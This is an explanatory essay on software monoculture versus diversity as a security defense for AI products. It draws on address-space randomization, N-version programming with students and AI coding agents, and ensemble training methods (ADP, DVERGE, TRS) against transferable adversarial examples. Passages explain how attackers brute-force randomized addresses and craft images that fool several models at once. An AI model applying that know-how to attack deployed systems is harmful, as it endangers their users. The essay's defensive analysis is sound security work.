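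The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider examined which attacks a monoculture makes worse. In 2007 they held a workshop for the US Air Force, which was planning to run nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), the resulting report, distinguishes three kinds of attack. The last column of the table adds examples from AI systems.

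| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of a monoculture | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Helps defenders, because experts can prepare one setup carefully | A Zapier setup that approved tool calls automatically |
| Technology | An error in the software's code or design | Helps attackers, because every machine has the error | The faulty WebP decoder inside Pillow |
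| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Helps defenders somewhat, because attackers have fewer kinds of machine to choose from | Model servers that run code contained in each other's messages |

The report advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops, but to add diversity by automatically making random changes to each copy of the software. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination a very sensible defense. The recommendation depended on configuration mistakes being the main weakness at the time. The workshop's participants believed they were, but had no data to confirm it. A uniform setup can also spread a mistake, as the Zapier default did.

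### Address-space randomization

Address-space randomization, which Windows Vista already included, was the main form of automatic diversity then in use. It changes where a program's code and data sit in memory each time the program starts.

Many attacks on memory errors overwrite a stored address that tells the program which instruction to run next. The attacker replaces it with the address of a useful function, such as one that runs commands, in a library the program has already loaded. Without randomization, that function may have the same address on every computer with the same software, so one prepared attack works on all of them. With randomization, the address is

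address = standard starting point + position in the library + random offset.

The attacker can look up the first two numbers but not the third. A wrong guess usually crashes the program instead of giving the attacker control. The crash protects data but interrupts the service, which is a serious drawback for the Air Force.

The defense fails if the program reveals an address, because everything in a region of memory moves by the same offset. Suppose one function is at position 1,000 in a library and another is at 5,000. If an error message shows that the first is at address 751,000, the random offset is 750,000 and the second function must be at 755,000. The attack on vLLM, the program for running language models, started with such a leak.

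An attacker can also find the offset by guessing. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux machine, where the offset for libraries had only 65,536 possible values. They recreated a known type of memory error and sent the server guesses at the address of a function that makes a program pause. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds instead of closing at once. The server replaced each crashed process with a new one that had the same offset, so the attacker could rule out every failed guess. Finding the offset took 32,768 guesses on average, and the whole attack averaged 216 seconds.

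Choosing a new offset after every crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses, to 65,536. Increasing the number of possible offsets helps far more. Twelve more bits of randomness would extend the same search from 216 seconds to about ten days, and 64-bit computers have room for them. But the protection depends on how each operating system implements the randomization. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi, Carminati and colleagues, 2024) compared Linux, macOS and Windows and found that the positions of libraries became significantly less random after Linux 5.18.

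Randomizing memory addresses does not stop an attack that doesn't depend on them. The unsafe messages between model servers ran an attacker's commands through a normal feature of Python, wherever that feature was in memory. A resizing function computes the same weighted sums at any address, so an attack image that shows a sheep at full size still shows a wolf when shrunk. Developers have to change what the software does to stop these attacks.

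### Programs written separately

One way to make software diverse is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the programs process each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given programs will both fail on only one input in a million.

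*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

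If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on an input is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ) and P₁ is the chance that exactly one program fails. With the failure rates in the experiment, this predicts about 126 shared failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

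Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and separating the universities did not help, since programs from different universities also failed together. Several students made the same subtle errors in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method's reliability may fall well short of what independence predicts, not that the method is useless. They also cautioned that they had tested a single, fairly small problem.

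*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined each of 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the trial cases.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
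| Number expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

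Majority voting still reduced failures. Across every possible group of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. In 68% of the groups the vote never failed, but in most of those groups at least two of the three programs were already perfect.

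Developers may not get the same benefit on other tasks. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that the gains depend on the specification, the programming language and how the models generate the code. Earlier studies reviewed in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) trace shared failures partly to programs based on the same reading of an ambiguous specification. Writing more programs from that specification would not remove this cause.

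### One pipeline or four

These experiments measured failures on random inputs. To see how diversity affects an attacker, suppose 1,000 deployments of an AI product each need a pipeline (a combination of decoder, resizing code and encoder). Each available pipeline independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and an attacker who finds the flaw can break every deployment that uses that pipeline.

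If all 1,000 deployments use one pipeline, there is a 10% chance of losing all of them and a 90% chance of losing none. If 250 use each of four pipelines, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Deployments lost | One pipeline | Four pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 65.61% |
| 250 | – | 29.16% |
| 500 | – | 4.86% |
| 750 | – | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average loss | 100 | 100 |

Diversity leaves the average loss unchanged. It makes a total loss a thousand times less likely, but raises the chance of losing something from 10% to 34%. Whether this is better depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If the deployments are hospitals that can take each other's patients, losing all of them is much worse than four separate losses of 250. If harm grows with the square of the number lost, four pipelines cut the average harm by about two thirds. But if the deployments all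 hold the same secret, or trust each other enough that breaking into one gives access to the rest, any loss is a total loss and the single pipeline is safer. This is the trust attack that worried the Air Force's advisers.

The example leaves out the attacker's costs. Suppose a flaw costs $40,000 to find and exploit, and each broken deployment is worth $100 to the attacker. An attack on the single pipeline brings in $100,000, but an attack on one of the four brings in only $25,000 and is not worth attempting. Diversity can therefore also reduce the average loss from attackers who want money from many small targets. It does not deter them when one target is valuable enough to justify the cost.

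Shared flaws quickly reduce the benefit. Four pipelines may use different encoders but the same image decoder, or their encoders may have learned similar features. In the next table, each pipeline's total risk is still 10%, but some of that risk comes from a flaw common to all four.

| Chance of a flaw common to all four | Chance that all 1,000 fall | Chance that some fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 34% |
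| 1% | 1.0% | 32% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A 1% chance of a common flaw makes a total loss about 100 times as likely as it would be with independent pipelines. Adding more pipelines cannot reduce the risk below 1%, so finding and removing the part they share becomes more useful than adding variety.

Components can also fail together without a common flaw, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from research on software reliability to AI models that write code and AI models that check it. Let b(x) be the chance that the writer makes an error on task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that an error gets through is

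average of b · average of t + covariance of b and t.

Suppose the writer makes errors on 19% of the tasks in a hard half and 1% of those in an easy half, for an average of 10%. If the checker has the same error rates on each half, 1.81% of tasks end with an undetected error, compared with 1% if the two models' errors were independent. If the checker's rates are reversed, only 0.19% do. Deliberately chosen differences can therefore work better than independence. Researchers had already shown in theory that this was possible for programs written by different methods.

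Ghanem warns that two companies' models may have trained on much of the same public code, so a different vendor does not guarantee different weaknesses. A conventional code analyzer or a formal proof works differently from a model and does not share its blind spots for the errors it covers. The same reasoning favors area scaling over a second vulnerable resizing method, because area scaling removes one type of flaw, while a second vulnerable method helps only if its weaknesses happen to differ from the first's.

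### Who pays for the difference

A company with one deployment has a 10% risk in either arrangement, so it gains nothing from choosing a rare pipeline. A rare pipeline may even increase its risk, because fewer people test it and repair its flaws. If spreading the deployments over four less-tested pipelines raised each pipeline's risk to 15%, the average loss would rise from 100 to 150, but the chance of losing everything would still be only 0.05%.

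The benefit goes to those who depend on many deployments at once, such as an insurer, a government or the public, but they usually do not choose the library. Geer and colleagues saw this as a market failure and looked to governments to correct it through their purchases and through rules for important industries. A cloud provider that runs thousands of copies of a product, by contrast, would bear much of a total loss itself and could pay for several pipelines out of the savings.

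Some parts cannot vary. Schneier pointed out that computers must share some standards to communicate, and AI products likewise cannot avoid common formats such as JPEG and Unicode.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

A developer who owns several models can train them to differ. Starting them from different random numbers is not enough, because attacks still transfer between separately trained networks. Three methods for ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are combined) add a diversity goal to the training.

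Tianyu Pang and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) in 2019. It asks the models to agree on the right answer but disagree about the wrong ones. For a picture of a cat, one model might give its remaining probability to "dog" and another to "car", so that an attacker who pushes the picture toward "dog" has less effect on the second. To measure this, the method removes the correct label from each model's list of probabilities, scales what is left to length 1 and places the lists side by side in a matrix M. The diversity score is

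det(MᵀM).

For two models, this score equals 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the models spread their remaining probability identically and 1 if they give it to entirely different labels, and training rewards higher values.

DVERGE, from Huanrui Yang and colleagues in 2020, works on the weaknesses more directly. For each model in the group, it takes a picture s and makes a slightly altered version z that the model encodes like an unrelated picture x:

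minimize ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)‖² subject to |z − s| ≤ ε at every pixel,

where fᵢ is the output of one of the model's internal layers. This is the same matching attack that works on public encoders. DVERGE then trains the *other* models to give z the label of s, the picture a person would see. Each model thus learns to ignore the faint patterns that mislead its partners.

Transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training, which Zhuolin Yang and colleagues presented in 2021, penalizes the cosine between the models' gradients. In the derivation by Demontis and colleagues, that cosine determines how much of an attack transfers. But the gradients at an image only describe the effect of very small changes to it. If they change direction sharply nearby, models with perpendicular gradients at that image may still share a weakness a short distance away. TRS therefore also trains each model to respond smoothly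 to changes around the image.

All three methods improved on earlier ensembles in their designers' tests on small images. DVERGE did best against transferred attacks, and its advantage grew as the researchers added models. TRS outperformed six other ensembles when attackers had full access to the models. In 2020, however, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated ADP and twelve other published defenses by designing stronger attacks for each one. The attacks on ADP showed that models can give different wrong answers and still share weaknesses.

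A short calculation shows why even perfect diversity has limits. Suppose n models have gradients of equal length g, all perpendicular to one another. A small change of length ε along one model's gradient raises that model's error by εg and has no effect on the others, so nothing transfers. But an attacker who knows all the models can move along the sum of the gradients, which raises every model's error by

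εg / √n.

The attacker needs a change √n times as large to have the full effect on all n models at once, which is 1.7 times for three models and 4 times for sixteen. The computation needed to run the system grows in proportion to n. This calculation assumes small changes and perpendicular gradients, though real gradients are never perfectly perpendicular. It suggests that these methods should be better at stopping transfer than at stopping an attacker who has copies of all the models, and that each model also needs some robustness of its own. DVERGE's designers accordingly tested a version combined with training on adversarial examples.

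### One combined system or many different ones

Diverse models can run together in one product, or each can run in a different product. Suppose three models are each fooled by 10% of an attacker's images, independently of one another.

| Arrangement | What the attacker needs | Chance per image |
|---|---|---|
| One product, all three must approve | To fool all three | 0.1% |
| One product, majority vote | To fool at least two | 2.8% |
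| Three products with one model each | To break a particular product | 10% |
| Three products with one model each | To break any one of them | 27.1% |

Combining three models in one product protects that product's users, who pay for running all three. Using the models in separate products gives no extra protection to any one user, but it makes it harder to attack every product with the same image. An attacker who can make a new image for each product avoids that obstacle, so systemic adversarial robustness is measured by the number of attacks needed to break the whole group.

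A developer can also design the versions within one product so that an attack cannot work on all of them at once. *N-Variant Systems* describes this approach for ordinary software. Two variants of a program receive the same input, and a monitor stops them if they behave differently. For example, one variant might use only the lower half of the memory address range and the other only the upper half. An attack that needs a particular address can then work in at most one of them. Unlike address-space randomization, this protection does not depend on a secret, so a leaked address doesn't defeat it.

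Nobody can divide the weaknesses of neural networks so neatly. The nearest equivalent in image preprocessing would be to shrink each upload with two methods that read different pixels and compare the results. This should expose an image designed for one method, but ordinary pictures with fine patterns could also produce differences. An attacker could also try to place the hidden picture in both sets of pixels. The product would refuse service whenever the two results disagreed, and an attacker could cause such disagreements on purpose.

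Training methods such as DVERGE are better suited to a product that combines several models than to models from competing companies. One developer needs access to every model during training, and competitors are unlikely to share theirs. A single provider could, however, train a diverse group and give each customer a different member, much as operating systems give each computer a different memory layout. An attack developed on one customer's copy would then be less likely to work on the others, unless the attacker obtained several copies and targeted them all.

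### The debate on algorithmic monoculture

A separate debate concerns companies that all use the same algorithm to choose whom to hire or lend to. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), the 2021 work showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each company and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgments would. This applies directly to attacks, because each developer has good reasons to use the most popular encoder, but the danger comes from thousands of developers doing so.

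Critics of monoculture in hiring worry most that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it scores badly may be turned down everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (April 2026), Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against this and other objections. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one under any system. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates, in turn, and every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate is left out in two of six possible cases when the firms share a ranking and in 12 of 36 when they use separate rankings, which is a one-third chance either way.

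That argument does not carry over to security, because there is no fixed number of systems that must be broken, and an attack on one system succeeds or fails regardless of what happens to the others. The relevant comparison is a job market in which every firm hires anyone who scores above a set threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes in this case, because an applicant is more likely to be hired somewhere if the firms use different algorithms. They set the case aside because it assumes that diversity creates more jobs.

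Ten independent chances help a qualified applicant, but they also help someone trying to get a banned video onto any one of ten platforms. If each platform's filter independently has a 10% chance of missing the video, the video will get past at least one of them 65% of the time, compared with 10% if they all use the same filter. The shared filter is worse if the aim is to keep the video from appearing on all ten at once. The fairness argument for giving people more chances therefore has no general equivalent in security.

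Another argument for monoculture does apply to shared libraries. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm determines the outcomes. Flaws in a library may likewise be easier to find and correct when many systems share it.

Their strongest objection to monoculture is that several algorithms contain more information than one, much as averaging many people's guesses can cancel out their mistakes. They reply that everyone could use a single ensemble of all the algorithms, which would do at least as well as the separate ones and often better, if it were practical to build. This reply is weaker when there is an attacker. The ensemble may be harder to fool than any of its members, but an input that fools it works on every product that uses it, so all of them can still fail at once.

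Cohen and colleagues ask whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing on the same inputs. They measure conjunctive error, the chance that all k models get the same input wrong. Three models trained on independent datasets, each with a 20% chance of being wrong on some input, would all be wrong on it 0.8% of the time. When the models share a dataset, that chance depends on why they fail.

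When a model is wrong because of random choices made during training, retraining it with new random choices gives it a nearly independent chance of being right. Cohen and colleagues prove that joint error shrinks exponentially with the number of models if the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same random choices it usually produces the same model from different samples of data. Replicability supports diversity because it ensures that the model depends more on the random choices, which the developer can change, than on the sample, which is fixed.

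At other times the data lack examples that every model needs. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that looks unusual but is qualified for a loan. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the group is missing, all models trained on the sample may reject its members, however many models there are. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing joint error to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ), and that no training method can avoid this.

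The same gap can arise in security. If ten companies train their detectors on a public dataset that contains no examples of a certain kind of malicious file, all ten detectors may miss that kind. Adding new data that includes such files would help more than adding another detector trained on the same dataset.

The theory's guarantees are harder to apply to an attacker. They limit the chance of joint failure on an input fixed before the models train, while an attacker chooses the input afterwards and can keep searching. If each of 1,000 candidate inputs has a 1% chance of causing joint failure, an attacker who tests them all on copies of the models should expect to find about ten that work.
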